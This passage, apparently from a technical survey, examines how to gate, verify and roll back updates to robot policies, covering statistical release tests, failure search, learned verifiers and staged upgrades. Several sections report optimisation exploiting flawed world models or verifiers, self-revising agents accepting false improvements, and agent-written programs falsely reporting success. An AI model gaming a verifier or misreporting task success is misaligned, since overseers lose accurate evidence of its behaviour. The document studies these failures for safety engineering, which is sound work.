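Even when a candidate passes, the guarantee covers only the kinds of parcel the team sampled and the tasks it listed. It holds only if the trials are independent and neither policy changes during the test. Trials are not independent if the gripper wears out over the eleven hours, and a policy that keeps learning on the robot changes during the test.

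### The pushing simulation

Ma and Wu built a deliberately simple simulator to see how gates affect learning over several updates. A robot pushes an object once, choosing how hard, and succeeds if the object stops within 0.06 of a target distance. Ten tasks differ in how easily the object slides. The policy starts with two tasks, and the other eight arrive one at a time, each with four candidate updates. They repeated this with 32 random seeds and allowed each gate 2,000 test episodes per update.

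| Rule | Updates adopted | Final success on all ten tasks | Forgetting | Missed opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | 31.4% | 0 points | 100% |
| Direct fine-tuning, no gate | 100% | 28.1% | 79.9 points | 99.4% |
| Replay, no gate | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 0% |
| Hoeffding gate | 0% | 31.4% | 0 points | 100% |
| Paired gate | 37.1% | 59.6% | 0 points | 60.4% |

Forgetting here means the drop from a task's best success rate after the task arrives to its final success rate. An opportunity is a round in which at least one of the four candidates truly satisfied the contract. The rule misses the opportunity if it adopts none of the candidates that did. Because this counts rounds instead of candidates, a team that releases one of four good candidates has missed nothing.

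Direct fine-tuning did worse than leaving the robot unchanged. It accepted every update but still missed almost every learning opportunity, because the candidate it adopted nearly always damaged an old skill. The Hoeffding gate let through no harmful updates, but its results were identical to the frozen policy's. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) concludes from this result that gates should report how many learning opportunities they preserve as well as how well they control errors.

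The paired gate adopted about three updates in each run and then stopped, because the formula required more pairs than the episode budget allowed. For the first update, 2,000 episodes allow 333 pairs in each of three comparisons, well above the 117 required. After three adoptions there are six comparisons, and the same budget allows only 166 pairs in each. A fourth attempt requires 185 pairs even if the old skills are unchanged, and later attempts require more, so the gate could no longer approve a candidate that left the old skills as they were.

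More trials would have helped. In a separate comparison, every gate judged the same stream of 256 updates. The paired gate accepted 81 updates with 2,000 episodes per update and 229 with 20,000, and none of these updates broke the contract. The Hoeffding gate accepted none in either case. A third gate, which adjusts its limits to the variation in the results, accepted none with 2,000 episodes and 195 with 20,000. A fixed number of trials is therefore a poor plan for a robot whose list of skills keeps growing, and the shortage of trials may go unnoticed until the gate stops accepting updates.

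Missed opportunities are hard to measure outside a simulator. Ma and Wu could tell which candidates were truly good because they tested each one on 4,096 starting positions per task. For the paired gate, this produced about 1.3 million outcomes per run, which would take a real arm two and a half years at one minute each. A depot could instead retest a random sample of deferred candidates more thoroughly, but some cases would stay unresolved.

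### Why replay won without a gate

Ungated replay learned all ten tasks perfectly. Of its 256 updates, 15 broke the contract, always because the gain on the new task was too small and never because an old skill got worse. A gate therefore had no damage to prevent, and each deferral only delayed learning.

Replay was easy in the simulator because the policy was given the identity of each task, the replay store held every demonstration, and a single adjustable number was enough to learn each task. Replay is less dependable on real arms, as Zhu and colleagues found when they alternated one-arm and two-arm tasks. Ma and Wu don't claim that their gate beats replay, and they say it still needs to be tested on physical robots and VLAs.

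Whether a gate is worth having depends mostly on how often updates do harm and how serious the harm is. Suppose a gate stops every harmful update but fails to approve 60% of the good ones, as the paired gate roughly did. If the harm from a bad update is as large as the benefit from a good one, the gate is worth having only when more than three in eight updates are harmful. If the harm is ten times as large, because tubes arrive crushed or someone gets hurt, the threshold falls to about one in eighteen. This calculation ignores how early skills help later ones, but it shows why average success isn't enough to decide whether a robot that works near people should have a gate.

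*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes two other simulated studies that favour gates. In one, Robo-COP reached 73.8% success when it adopted a fine-tuned policy only after verifying an improvement, and 65.8% when it fine-tuned on a fixed schedule. In the other, an AI agent repeatedly revised the software around a robot's model. Accepting every revision made the robot worse within a few rounds, while keeping only revisions that outperformed the current version raised success from 51% to 67%. That gate used 100 trial runs per round, far fewer than the 702 episodes in the parcel example, so a loose gate can evidently be useful when many proposed changes are bad.

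### Which old version to compare with

Once version 8 goes into service, bags become a protected task too. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes a robot system that checks each candidate for losses on skills that earlier candidates added. But the team still has to choose which version to compare against for each skill.

Comparing each candidate only with its immediate predecessor allows a slow decline. Tube success could go from 90% to 86% to 82%, with every step inside the five-point margin. Comparing only with the first released version can miss the loss of later gains. Ma and Wu give the example of a skill whose success rate goes from 0.30 to 0.90 and then to 0.26. The last version passes because it is within 0.05 of the first, even though it has lost all of that improvement.

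Their remedy is reference promotion. A candidate that the gate accepts replaces the stored reference for an old task only if its lower limit on that task is zero or above, meaning the trials show it is at least as good as the reference. In the example, the version at 0.90 becomes the reference and the one at 0.26 fails. In the slow decline, the reference stays at the 90% version, so a candidate at 82% violates the contract. Promotion needs no extra trials because the gate has already calculated the limit.

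The method protects only improvements large enough to prove. If tube success rises one point at a time, the reference may never change, and a later candidate can lose all of those points and more and still pass. The team also has to keep several old versions working, with their scaling files and camera settings, because the gate reruns them. Ma and Wu cap the number of references, and a task that drops off the list loses its protection. Their simulation couldn't show how much promotion helps, because most skills were near perfect as soon as the policy learned them.

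### Stopping a test early

Ma and Wu fix the number of trials in advance, but operators rarely do. They watch results come in, stop when the answer looks clear, and run a few more trials when it doesn't. With an ordinary statistical test, this raises the error rate, because each look at the data is another chance to mistake random variation for a real difference.

In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) designed a test called STEP that lets an evaluator check results during the trials and stop early. The evaluator chooses an error limit and a maximum number of trials. STEP then works out in advance which scores would end the test at each stage, spreading the error limit over the whole sequence. On a towel-folding task, the weaker policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and the stronger in 92%, and STEP could have stopped after 19 to 23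 trials of each.

Even 100 trials per policy may be too few when two policies perform similarly. One VLA put a carrot on a plate in 68 of 100 trials and another did so in 76, but neither STEP nor the two other sequential tests showed which was better. Robot studies typically run 10 to 60 trials, so many published differences of this size may be noise.

More detailed scores help. N-SCORE, from Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, accepts partial credit and keeps a running measure of evidence $X$, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials,

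$$X_{\text{new}} = X_{\text{old}}\,\bigl(1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{candidate}} - r_{\text{incumbent}})\bigr)$$

where each $r$ is a score between 0 and 1, and $\xi$, also between 0 and 1, sets how strongly one result counts. The method chooses $\xi$ from earlier trials only. If the candidate is no better, $X$ has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An evaluator who wants a 5% error limit can therefore stop the moment it gets there. With $\xi$ held at 0.5, eight clear wins in a row would be enough.

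On five hardware tasks with a planned total of 500 trials, N-SCORE needed 286 trials using partial credit, while STEP needed 376 using only success or failure. Partial credit has a drawback for a release gate, because a policy can earn more of it without finishing more jobs.

Training often produces several candidates that the team has to rank. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends N-SCORE to this case. When one comparison is settled, the method reassigns its share of the error allowance to the comparisons still undecided, and it directs further trials to policies whose order is unclear. On a four-policy benchmark, this took around half as many hardware trials as splitting the allowance equally. Simulator results can guide the order of testing, and a bad simulator wastes trials but doesn't weaken the guarantee. In a towel-folding test, however, even a good simulator reduced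 the number of trials only from 204 to 195.

On a larger benchmark of seven policies, AnyRank could not separate the best five after 5,106 trials. Their average scores ran from 0.40 to 0.46. The benchmark's own leaderboard method ranked all seven, but its ranking changed as more data arrived. A team with five similar candidates may do better to pick one with a method that needs fewer trials and use the trials it saves on the protected tasks.

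Sequential tests don't yet replace Ma and Wu's gate. They mostly test whether a candidate is better, which is the right question for bags, but for boxes and tubes a test must show that any loss is small. Like the fixed-size test, they also require independent trials under constant conditions.

### Tolerating a few bad updates

Ma and Wu's contract limits the chance of accepting even one bad update over the robots' whole service life. Research on software agents that revise their own prompts and tools suggests this standard can be too strict to allow much progress. *SGM* (2025), which proposes a gate of this type, warns that controlling overall error doesn't make the required evidence practical to collect.

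Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested two versions of that gate on question-answering and coding tasks. Each version judged 900 attempted updates; one accepted none and the other accepted three. A greedy gate, which takes any candidate with a higher test score, accepted far more, but on average 46% of those were not improvements. *PACE* (2026) found the same weakness with small language models. Its greedy gate made 13 to 21 changes per run, and at least 72% of them were false improvements.

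Gao and colleagues propose a middle course called TRUST. It limits the expected share of accepted updates that reduce performance by more than a set margin, so a record of good updates allows some leeway on later ones. It also combines early stopping with a test for small losses, and a robot gate would need both. On average, under 3% of the updates it accepted failed to improve the agent.

The final scores were closer than those error rates suggest. TRUST gained 24.8 points on average and the greedy gate about 23.6. The greedy gate improved quickly at first but then lost some of its gains, and TRUST overtook it in the later rounds. The two differed more in how far their scores fell along the way. The greedy gate's worst drop averaged 5 points, while TRUST's averaged less than 0.1. Unlike a software agent, which can go through such a drop on a test server, a parcel fleet would go through it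 in the depot.

TRUST's settings would also need tightening for robots. In these experiments, its guarantee allowed up to 30% of accepted updates to lose ten points or more, though far fewer did. A depot might accept that risk for boxes sorted per hour, where a bad week costs money and the next update can fix the problem. For grip force or distance from people, it would have reason to keep the stricter rule and run the trials it requires.

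## Using verification results to revise a policy

When a release gate rejects version 8, the team still has recordings of what went wrong. Using them to improve the policy takes six steps: state a property, search for a violation, find its cause, choose a revision, recheck, and attach the finding to the new version. The recheck is the easiest step to get wrong, because a policy revised to pass a test will usually pass it, even if the robot is no safer.

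### A speed violation, step by step

Suppose the depot requires an arm to keep its gripper below 0.25 metres per second whenever a person is within one metre. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The team first writes this property in a form that software can check. Robotics researchers often use Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. It gives each episode a margin, which for this rule is, slightly simplified,

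$$\rho = \min_{t:\; d_t < 1} (0.25 - v_t)$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance to the nearest person in metres, and $v_t$ is the gripper's speed. A negative margin means a violation, so a peak of 0.40 metres per second gives −0.15. A run that peaks at 0.24 passes by only 0.01, which a plain pass or fail would not show.

The service log records few people, so an engineer searches for violations by pushing a mannequin on a trolley towards the arm from different directions. In one run, with a long tube in the gripper, the speed reaches 0.40.

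The cause of the violation lies earlier in the recording, because by the time the violation occurs the arm is moving too fast to slow down in time. *VESPA* (2026), a method for adapting policies after a failed safety check, starts from the unsafe states and uses a model of the system's motion to undo the recorded actions one at a time, until it reaches a state where a different action could still have helped. In the depot, 0.6 seconds before the violation, the policy starts a fast swing while the mannequin is 1.8 metres away and already in view. The engineer then edits the mannequin out of the images and runs the policy on them again. If the commanded speed stays the same, the policy is not responding to people.

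After choosing a revision, the team tests the revised policy on the failing scenes and the protected tasks. It should also rerun version 7, the unrevised policy, on the failing scenes. If version 7 breaks the limit at random in a third of runs, two thirds of the scenes that failed once will pass a second time without any revision.

*SUN* (2026) automates a similar loop for programs that define a robot's task before policy training begins. An AI agent repairs the earliest failure, keeps every requirement that has already passed, and resubmits the program. The system finalizes a separate success check before the agent starts writing, and this check catches programs that report success when the task is not done, such as when a drawer is still shut. The system accepts a program if at least one run in a batch succeeds and none produces a false report. One successful run may be enough to screen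 a task description, but it would be far too little evidence for releasing a policy.

Finally, the team attaches a record of the finding to version 8, listing the property, the failing scenes, the suspected cause, the remedy and the recheck results. Whoever trains version 11 next year then knows to include the trolley.

### Three ways to slow the arm

The team could add training data. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) starts with input changes that alter the policy's actions when they shouldn't, pairs each altered input with the expert's original action, and fine-tunes on a mixture of these pairs and the original demonstrations. This needs no new demonstrations, but it only works if the right action stays the same, as it would after a change of lighting. A person walking up to the arm should change the action, so for that case the depot has to record new demonstrations of slow movement near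 people.

Retraining also changes the policy everywhere. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues warn in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) that it can introduce new failures, so the robot's team has to retest every protected task. Even successful retraining makes fast swings rarer but does not impose a speed limit.

If verification shows that a robot arm moves too fast near people, a limiter outside the policy can correct this without changing the policy's weights. The limiter is a small program that reads the distance to the nearest person from a safety sensor and scales down any command that is too fast. Parcel handling stays the same when nobody is near. If the arm needs 0.3 seconds to slow down, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 0.4 metres before it does. To slow the arm before the person comes within 1 metre, the limiter must therefore start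 when they are at least 1.4 metres away, and earlier if the arm is moving towards them.

The limiter fails if the sensor misses someone. A policy that learned to swing bags quickly may also drop them when the limiter slows the arm, so the team still has to test parcel handling with the limiter active. The limiter can also hide that a policy is getting worse. If version 9 commands excessive speeds twice as often as version 8, the arm's measured speed near people will look the same, so the team should log how often the limiter intervenes.

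The quickest remedy is to narrow the operating conditions. The depot could stop the arms whenever the walkway gate is open. If people pass through 40 times in an eight-hour shift and each stop lasts 30 seconds, the arms lose 20 minutes, or about 4% of the shift. This requires no new learning, but the interlock must be hard for staff to bypass.

These remedies work best together. The depot could close the walkway the same day, reopen it once the limiter has passed its tests, and then retrain the policy so that the limiter intervenes less often.

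### What a proof, a test and a learned score can establish

| Method | If it finds no violation | If it finds a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | None is possible, provided the mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings is right | The violation may be real, or the calculation may be too cautious |
| Generated tests | None occurred in the cases tested | The team has a specific failure to reproduce |
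| Learned verifier | The behaviour looks acceptable to a model that can be wrong | A person or a physical test should check the case |

Reachability analysis is one way to prove that a robot is safe. It calculates a region that contains every state the robot could reach from any of its possible starting states. If that region contains no unsafe states, the robot is safe from every starting state, which no number of tests can show. But the calculated region is usually larger than the true one, and the excess can grow at each time step until the region includes unsafe states that the robot can't actually reach.

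Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) report in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that methods of this kind need very accurate models of the robot. Researchers have mostly demonstrated them in small simulations of systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars. Another approach, Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, traditionally divides the robot's possible states into a grid, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A six-joint arm has twelve dimensions (six angles and six speeds), so a grid with 50 points per dimension has about $2.4 \times 10^{20}$ cells, not including any dimensions for the parcel or the person.

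A VLA with billions of weights is far larger than the policies in these demonstrations. Proving that it always slows down near people would also require a mathematical model of how people look to the camera. The limiter is more realistic to verify because it uses only one distance and one speed. A proof could show that it always reduces the command in time, as long as the sensor is correct. This is a strong reason to put the most important limits outside the policy.

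### Searching for failures

Failures of VLAs tend to cluster in particular scenes, so random tests can miss them. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, built a search that learns where they are. It runs a scene, adds the result to its data, and retrains a small model that predicts failure from the object's type, position and orientation. One version of the search then picks the candidate scene with the highest score:

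$$\text{score} = \alpha\, p + (1-\alpha)\, d$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of failure and $d$ measures how different the scene is from those already tested. The weight $\alpha$ rises to 0.85 during the search, so the search starts broadly and later concentrates on scenes where $p$ is high.

Kanwal and colleagues tested four VLAs in simulation on a single task, picking up one of seven objects. They repeated each 200-test search ten times.

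| Policy | Failures in random tests | Failures in the best guided search |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 65.3% |
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 60.0% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 97.5% |

Spreading the tests out without predicting failures did little better than random testing, so the prediction accounts for almost all of the gain.

GR00T-N1.6's success rate fell from 64.4% to 34.7% on scenes that the search picked because they looked hard, though the policy never changed. The lower figure therefore doesn't estimate how often the robot would fail in service. A depot should also be careful when comparing versions on such scenes, because those found by searching on version 7 are hard for version 7 in particular. Version 8 may do better on them only because its weak spots are elsewhere. The depot can use the old scenes to check the repair, but it needs a new search on version 8 to find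 what the repair broke.

The same kind of search could look for low speed margins instead of failed pickups. A search that finds none would prove nothing about untested scenes.

### Training on episodes that a verifier has steered

Learned verifiers are attractive because they can score far more behaviour than people can watch. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed about 150 robot verifiers of all kinds and found a consistent trade-off. A high score is weaker evidence about the task when the verdict is easier to obtain, earlier or more frequent. A person who watches the real robot is slow but judges the outcome directly. A policy's confidence in its own actions takes almost no effort to read, but it reflects the policy more than what happened to the parcel.

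*Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026) presents VERITAS, a system that uses a learned verifier first to steer a robot and then to retrain it. At the start of a task, a vision-language model draws a path on the camera image. The policy then proposes five short action sequences at a time, and the robot carries out the one that would keep its gripper closest to the path. Steering without retraining raised success rates by an average of 12.6 percentage points in simulation and 35 on real robots.

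Zhang and Shah then saved 656 successful simulated episodes and fine-tuned the original policy on them. In an evaluation of 960 episodes, average success on four tasks rose by 9.7 percentage points. Most of the gain came from stacking blocks, where success rose from 31.3% to 59.2%. If the average weights the tasks equally, the other three improved by an average of only about 3.6 points.

On real robots, training on 20 to 100 of the policy's own verified episodes gave results similar to training on the same number of human demonstrations. With 50 episodes, for example, the policy put a carrot on a plate in 14 of 20 trials after training on its own episodes and in 13 of 20 after training on human ones. The comparison makes it plausible that verified episodes can replace some human demonstrations, but with so few trials it can't show that the two are equally good.

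For the depot, the method has two gaps. Zhang and Shah evaluated the fine-tuned policies on the tasks used for fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether the policies got worse at other tasks. The verifier also scores only the gripper's path in the image. A fast swing along that path scores as well as a slow one, so fine-tuning could teach the policy to repeat the speed violation.

### Optimising against a learned simulator

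A flaw in the verifier is unlikely to matter when there are only five candidates from a competent policy. The risk grows when training or search can try many more options, because it may find ones that the verifier overrates.

World models leave the most room for misleading test results, since they generate the whole episode. As Wan and colleagues note, a generated video can show a robot succeeding at a task where the real robot would have failed. Anyone who uses such a video as a test therefore has to judge both whether the policy did well and whether the world model got the outcome right. In one project they describe, people rated generated videos, and the developers then trained another model to reproduce those ratings on a much larger collection. This saves much labour, but an error in either the world model or the rating model can affect the result.

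A learned simulator can still evaluate updates well when its errors are small. Ma and Wu's main pushing simulation included a gate that relied only on a learned simulator. It adopted 223 of 256 updates and reached 98.4% final success, compared with 59.6% for the paired gate that used independent trials. Six of the adopted updates broke the contract, all by damaging an old skill.

A separate test checks what happens when the simulator is wrong. In this test, a push of strength $a$ moves an object by $a - 0.35a^2$. The learned simulator is a straight line fitted to 32 gentle pushes, with strengths between 0.05 and 0.3, where the true curve is nearly straight. A search then looks for a push that lands the object near 0.65.

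A typical fit predicts that a push of $a$ moves the object about $0.92a$, so a push of 0.71 is about right in the simulator. The real object stops at 0.53, which misses the target by 0.12, twice the allowed error.

Ma and Wu ran an adaptive search of 256 queries, in which each new guess varied the best one so far. Success in the learned simulator then exceeded true success by an average of 40.8 percentage points. When they drew new random targets for every query, the average gap was 41.9 points. Both averages are uncertain, with intervals from about 25 to 55 points over 32 runs. When the true relationship was linear, so the simulator had the right form, the gaps were under half a point.

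The search's reported score for its best push was even less accurate, because that push had also been lucky with the 16 targets used to score it. Luck added 11.5 points when the search reused its targets and 19.3 when it drew new ones, so the winning scores overstated true success by about 52 and 61 points in total. Ma and Wu don't claim that adaptive search always exploits a simulator more than random guessing does.

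Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, prove that even models better than a crude simulator have a version of this problem. They call a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that actually performs better. They show that when policies can vary continuously, a world model either orders all policies correctly, gives them all the same value, or reverses at least one pair. A model therefore can't treat only some unequal policies as equal without also putting at least one pair in the wrong order.

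Some small change to the policy will look like an improvement in the model but make things worse in reality, so the model ranks the policies before and after that change in the wrong order. This is still true if the team considers only policies that are close to the best.

The theorem covers systems with finitely many states and actions, and the reversals may be too small to matter. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore also work out when large reversals are impossible. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, no reversal can exceed $\varepsilon$ as long as

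$$\delta < \frac{\varepsilon}{H^2}$$

where $H$ is the effective planning horizon in steps and $\delta$ is the model's largest error in the probability of what happens next. Suppose a task takes a minute at ten decisions a second, so $H$ is 600, and the team will tolerate a reversal worth a tenth of the maximum score, so $\varepsilon$ is 60. The simulator's error at each step must then be below 1 in 6,000. This is a cautious, worst-case requirement, but the $H^2$ shows why a world model is much safer to use for a second of motion than for a whole job.

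### Why the same evidence can't revise and approve

Once a team has used evidence to revise a policy, that evidence can be misleading in two ways. The revision may fit only the particular cases in the evidence. For example, the arm may learn to slow down for a mannequin on a trolley but not for a person crouching to pick up a label. New cases can expose this problem. The revision may also exploit an error in the simulator or verifier. More cases from the same source will repeat that error, as the 41.9-point gap shows, so the team needs evidence from another source to expose it. For a robot, that usually means physical trials.

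This is why Ma and Wu require new trials for every attempt. If the gate rejects version 8 for dropping tubes, the team can study those drops and train on them, but it can't count those trials towards approving the next candidate.

In the speed case, the team might put half of the failing scenes into training and keep the other half to check the repair. The team can't use either half to approve the release, because both came from the same search on version 7. For approval, someone who didn't work on the repair could choose new ways of approaching the arm, and the team would measure speeds on the real robot.

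A formal proof covers every case in its model instead of a sample, so the same method can guide a repair and then verify it without overfitting to chosen cases. Kresse and colleagues repair controllers this way with ReachECO, which turns a failed reachability analysis into explicit constraints on what the controller may do. The proof still depends on the model of the system, and a repair could pass because of an error in that model, so physical trials remain useful.

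### Can an isolated skill skip the retest?

Retesting protected tasks takes most of the robot time in the parcel example. Ma and Wu note that a structural proof that an update can't change old behaviour could replace these tests. ReachECO provides something close to such a proof for a special kind of controller that compiles into a logic circuit. Its repairs change the controller only in the regions they target. Kresse and colleagues demonstrated it on three control benchmarks, all far simpler than a VLA.

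For VLAs, the nearest equivalent is to freeze the existing weights and put each new skill in its own adapter. *CLARE* (Römer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a policy of about 200 million weights, adding roughly 2% more for each task. The robot receives no task label, so a router chooses an adapter based on what the robot currently senses. Each task has small networks that learn to reconstruct the policy's internal signals during that task, and the router picks the adapter linked to the network with the lowest reconstruction error.

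With CLARE, success on old tasks fell by an average of only 0.3 to 1.9 points on three simulated LIBERO sequences of ten tasks, compared with 21 to 25 points for replay. The advantage over replay may be smaller for larger policies, since Liu and colleagues found almost no forgetting when they used replay with π0. CLARE learned new tasks slightly less well than replay did, at 89.7% against 94.4% on one sequence.

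In a test of five tasks on a real robot arm, old skills improved by an average of 2.9 points. But each result came from only ten trials, and the success rate for putting a bowl on a plate fell from 100% to 80%, then rose to 90%, as the arm learned other tasks. The experiment can rule out a large loss of skill, but not a loss of five or ten points.

Behaviour can change even when the weights are frozen, because every update adds options for the router. A tube in soft plastic wrapping might look more like a bag, so the router could send it to the bag adapter. Römer and colleagues recognise this risk and add extra networks even to layers that get no new adapter, because otherwise an old task could activate a newer adapter and fail unpredictably. The low forgetting is therefore an experimental result that depends on how well the router works, and the design doesn't guarantee it.

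Isolation can still save trials if the team checks the router directly. It can take logged tube episodes from version 7 and run version 8 on the same inputs, with the same random numbers. If the router picks the same adapters at every step, version 8 would have acted identically throughout the episode, and the outcome would have been the same. Let $q$ be the probability that a tube episode contains at least one changed choice. Then

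$$|g_{\text{tubes}}| \le q$$

where $g_{\text{tubes}}$ is the difference in success rate between the two versions. With 300 independent logged episodes and no changed choices, the team can be 95% confident that $q$ is below 1%, without moving an arm. An ordinary fine-tuned policy can't use this shortcut, because it changes nearly every action slightly, and the log doesn't show what would have happened next.

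The calculation assumes that future tubes will resemble the logged ones, and that the scaling file, cameras and timing stay the same. Selecting the adapter by barcode would be simpler still, because the router could then never mistake a tube for a bag. With or without the barcode, the bag adapter needs the full set of trials, including those with the mannequin, because the tube logs don't record how fast the robot swings a bag past a person.

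## Experiments with staged upgrades and rollback

Once a candidate version passes its bench tests, the team can replace the old version on all working robots at once or in reversible stages. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in simulation. Direct upgrades often put unsafe versions in control of the robot. Staged upgrades never did, though that result depends a good deal on which faults the researchers planted and how they counted them.

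### Four checks and seven stages

In this design, a robot's skills, such as grasping and placing, are separate modules. Each module has a manifest, a machine-readable description of its inputs, permissions and recovery routines. A new version of a module goes through four compatibility checks. "Policy" here means the robot's operating rules, not a learned policy. The faults below are parcel-handling examples of what the checks are meant to catch.

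| Check | What has to hold | A fault it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The existing software can still call the skill | Version 8 needs a parcel-type field that the scheduler doesn't send |
| Policy | Existing rules still cover everything the skill may do | Version 8 commands the motors directly, bypassing the speed limiter |
| Behaviour | Success, timing, retries, rule violations, anomalies and recoveries stay close to the old version's | Version 8 places more tubes but retries failed grips far more often |
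| Recovery | The robot can still stop safely and return to the old version | Version 8 drops the safe-stop routine that rollback relies on |

Qin and colleagues give an example of why the last two checks are needed. A new grasping skill grips 40% harder and skips an alignment step. Every grip stays below the hard force limit, so a filter that judges one action at a time allows them all. Throughput and success improve, but anomalies rise from 5% to 18% of runs. The rollback procedure also needs the alignment step that the new skill skips.

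The candidate then moves through seven stages:

1. The system registers the candidate but does not let it run.
2. It applies the four checks. An interface failure means immediate rejection.
3. It tests the candidate in a sandbox, an isolated environment with added noise, delays and missing tools.
4. It runs the candidate in shadow, on the same live inputs as the incumbent.
5. It activates the candidate if the evidence meets preset thresholds, which are stricter where people share the space and may require a person's approval.
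6. It monitors the active version for drift.
7. It rolls back or demotes a version that drifts, and stores the history.

### Six rounds of upgrades

The test robot was an arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects in PyBullet, a physics simulator. For each of these three skills, the researchers made six harmless upgrades and eight with planted faults. They ran six rounds of upgrades with 15 random seeds and compared staged upgrades with direct replacement and with a robot that never changed.

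| Result in the last round | No upgrades | Direct upgrades | Staged upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Episodes that broke or nearly broke a rule | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

An unsafe activation is an activated version that leads to unsafe behaviour. The 60% is a share of activated versions, not of the robot's episodes.

In Qin and colleagues' experiments, direct upgrades raised the robot's average success rate by 7.4 points over the unchanged robot's, and staged upgrades raised it by 1.9. Staged upgrading therefore kept about a quarter of the benefit, although the researchers say it keeps most of it. The difference between direct and staged upgrades could still be due to chance, and they estimate that it would take 25 to 30 seeds to find out.

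Another test hints at why so little of the gain survived. It ran the pipeline with three sets of thresholds, for simulation, ordinary robot work and spaces shared with people. The pipeline stopped every faulty candidate in all three. The paper also reports a "false acceptance" rate of 54% in simulation and 64% in shared spaces, but that label can't be right if no faulty candidate got through. The paper attributes the rise to stricter thresholds rejecting some harmless candidates, so the figures probably mean that the pipeline rejected more than half of the good upgrades. In the main screening test, however, it accepted all of them.

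One full run of the main comparison took 89 milliseconds, but a single candidate takes 2 to 5 seconds in PyBullet, so at least the timed run must have used something simpler.

### How much of the zero comes from the rule

A system that blocks every faulty candidate update has, by definition, no unsafe activations, and the same is true of a robot that never changes. A count of zero unsafe activations is therefore impressive only to the extent that the faults were hard to detect.

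Most of the faults were easy to detect because Qin and colleagues designed them to break properties that the checks measure. The interface faults scored 0.50 against a threshold of 0.95, and the policy faults scored 0.83 against 0.90. The checks blocked the same 18 of 24 faulty candidates with every seed. This confirms that the checks work as programmed, but it gives little evidence of how they would handle faults nobody anticipated. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this and want to test faults that arise in real training.

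None of the 18 candidates failed the recovery check. The candidates with weakened recovery were among the six that passed all four checks, so there was no case in the screening test where the recovery check blocked a candidate.

The paper reports that later stages caught those six cases. One of those stages is online monitoring, which starts only after activation. A faulty version that monitoring catches has therefore already controlled the robot, but it is not counted as unsafe if the system withdraws it in time.

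The ablation, which estimates what happens without each stage, supports this reading. Without rollback, unsafe activations rise from zero to 8.3%. Rollback can't prevent an activation, so the count of zero apparently leaves out some unsafe versions that ran and were then withdrawn. Withdrawing them is useful, but a depot manager who hears "no unsafe activations" will probably think that no unsafe version ever ran.

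The figure is 6.2% without shadow runs, 12.5% without the sandbox, and 16.7% with only the interface and policy checks. The researchers calculated these figures from logs of the full system instead of running the reduced systems. They report in one place that fresh runs of two variants agreed to within two points, but elsewhere they list such runs as future work.

The ablation also does not account for the six difficult candidates. For the full system and every reduced version, the shares of faulty candidates intercepted and activated add up to 75%. The missing 25% equals the size of the group that passed screening.

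The 60% rate for direct upgrades also results partly from the experiment's design. Direct upgrading activates every candidate, and 8 of the 14 candidates for each skill, or 57%, had planted faults. A team whose training rarely produces a bad version would see a much lower rate. The rule violations are better evidence because they are things the robot actually did. Staged upgrades kept violations near the unchanged robot's level, while direct upgrades nearly tripled them.

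### A trial on the job

Robo-COP, the system in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, tests candidate vision-language-action models (VLAs) during real work. Its orchestrator, a language model, completes tasks by combining scripted movements with calls to a VLA, and keeps written notes on what has worked. When the system has enough new data, it trains a candidate VLA and gives it a trial of up to 25 task attempts. During the trial, the system uses the candidate first for the skills it was trained on. If the candidate fails, the orchestrator can fall back on the current VLA or a scripted movement.

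Each candidate starts again from the original pretrained model, so it may lack a skill that an earlier update added. The system calls these earlier additions admitted skills and checks them separately. Adoption requires

$$\text{success in window} \ge b - 0.1, \qquad r_{\text{candidate}}(s) \ge r_{\text{incumbent}}(s) - 0.1$$

where $b$ is the task success rate in recent episodes served by the incumbent and $r(s)$ is the share of calls to admitted skill $s$ that finish. A language-model reviewer must also confirm that the candidate performed its target skills, because a fallback can rescue the task after the candidate fails.

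If any condition fails, the system reverts to the incumbent. If fewer than five episodes contain a call to the candidate, the window ends as "starved", and the system discards the candidate for lack of evidence. Otherwise, a candidate that hardly ran could look harmless.

The window is far too short to provide the confidence bounds of Ma and Wu's gate. Suppose the incumbent succeeds 70% of the time and a candidate only 55%. The candidate passes the task condition if it succeeds in at least 15 of 25 attempts, which would happen about 38% of the time. The reviewer may still reject it, but fallbacks can also raise the success rate.

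The check on admitted skills has larger gaps. It leaves out any skill with fewer than five calls in the window, so a candidate can pass even if it has lost a rarely used skill. It also counts a call as finished if the arm stops moving. The reviewer's instructions warn that this kind of completion does not prove success, but the reviewer judges only the new target skills. At the depot, the reviewer would check bags carefully, but the check on admitted skills would count a tube as placed if the arm stopped moving.

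### What the trial window achieved

Across ten simulated tasks, the system trained 12 candidates, adopted seven and reverted five. Its success rate was 73.8%, as reported earlier, compared with 64.8% when its policy was frozen.

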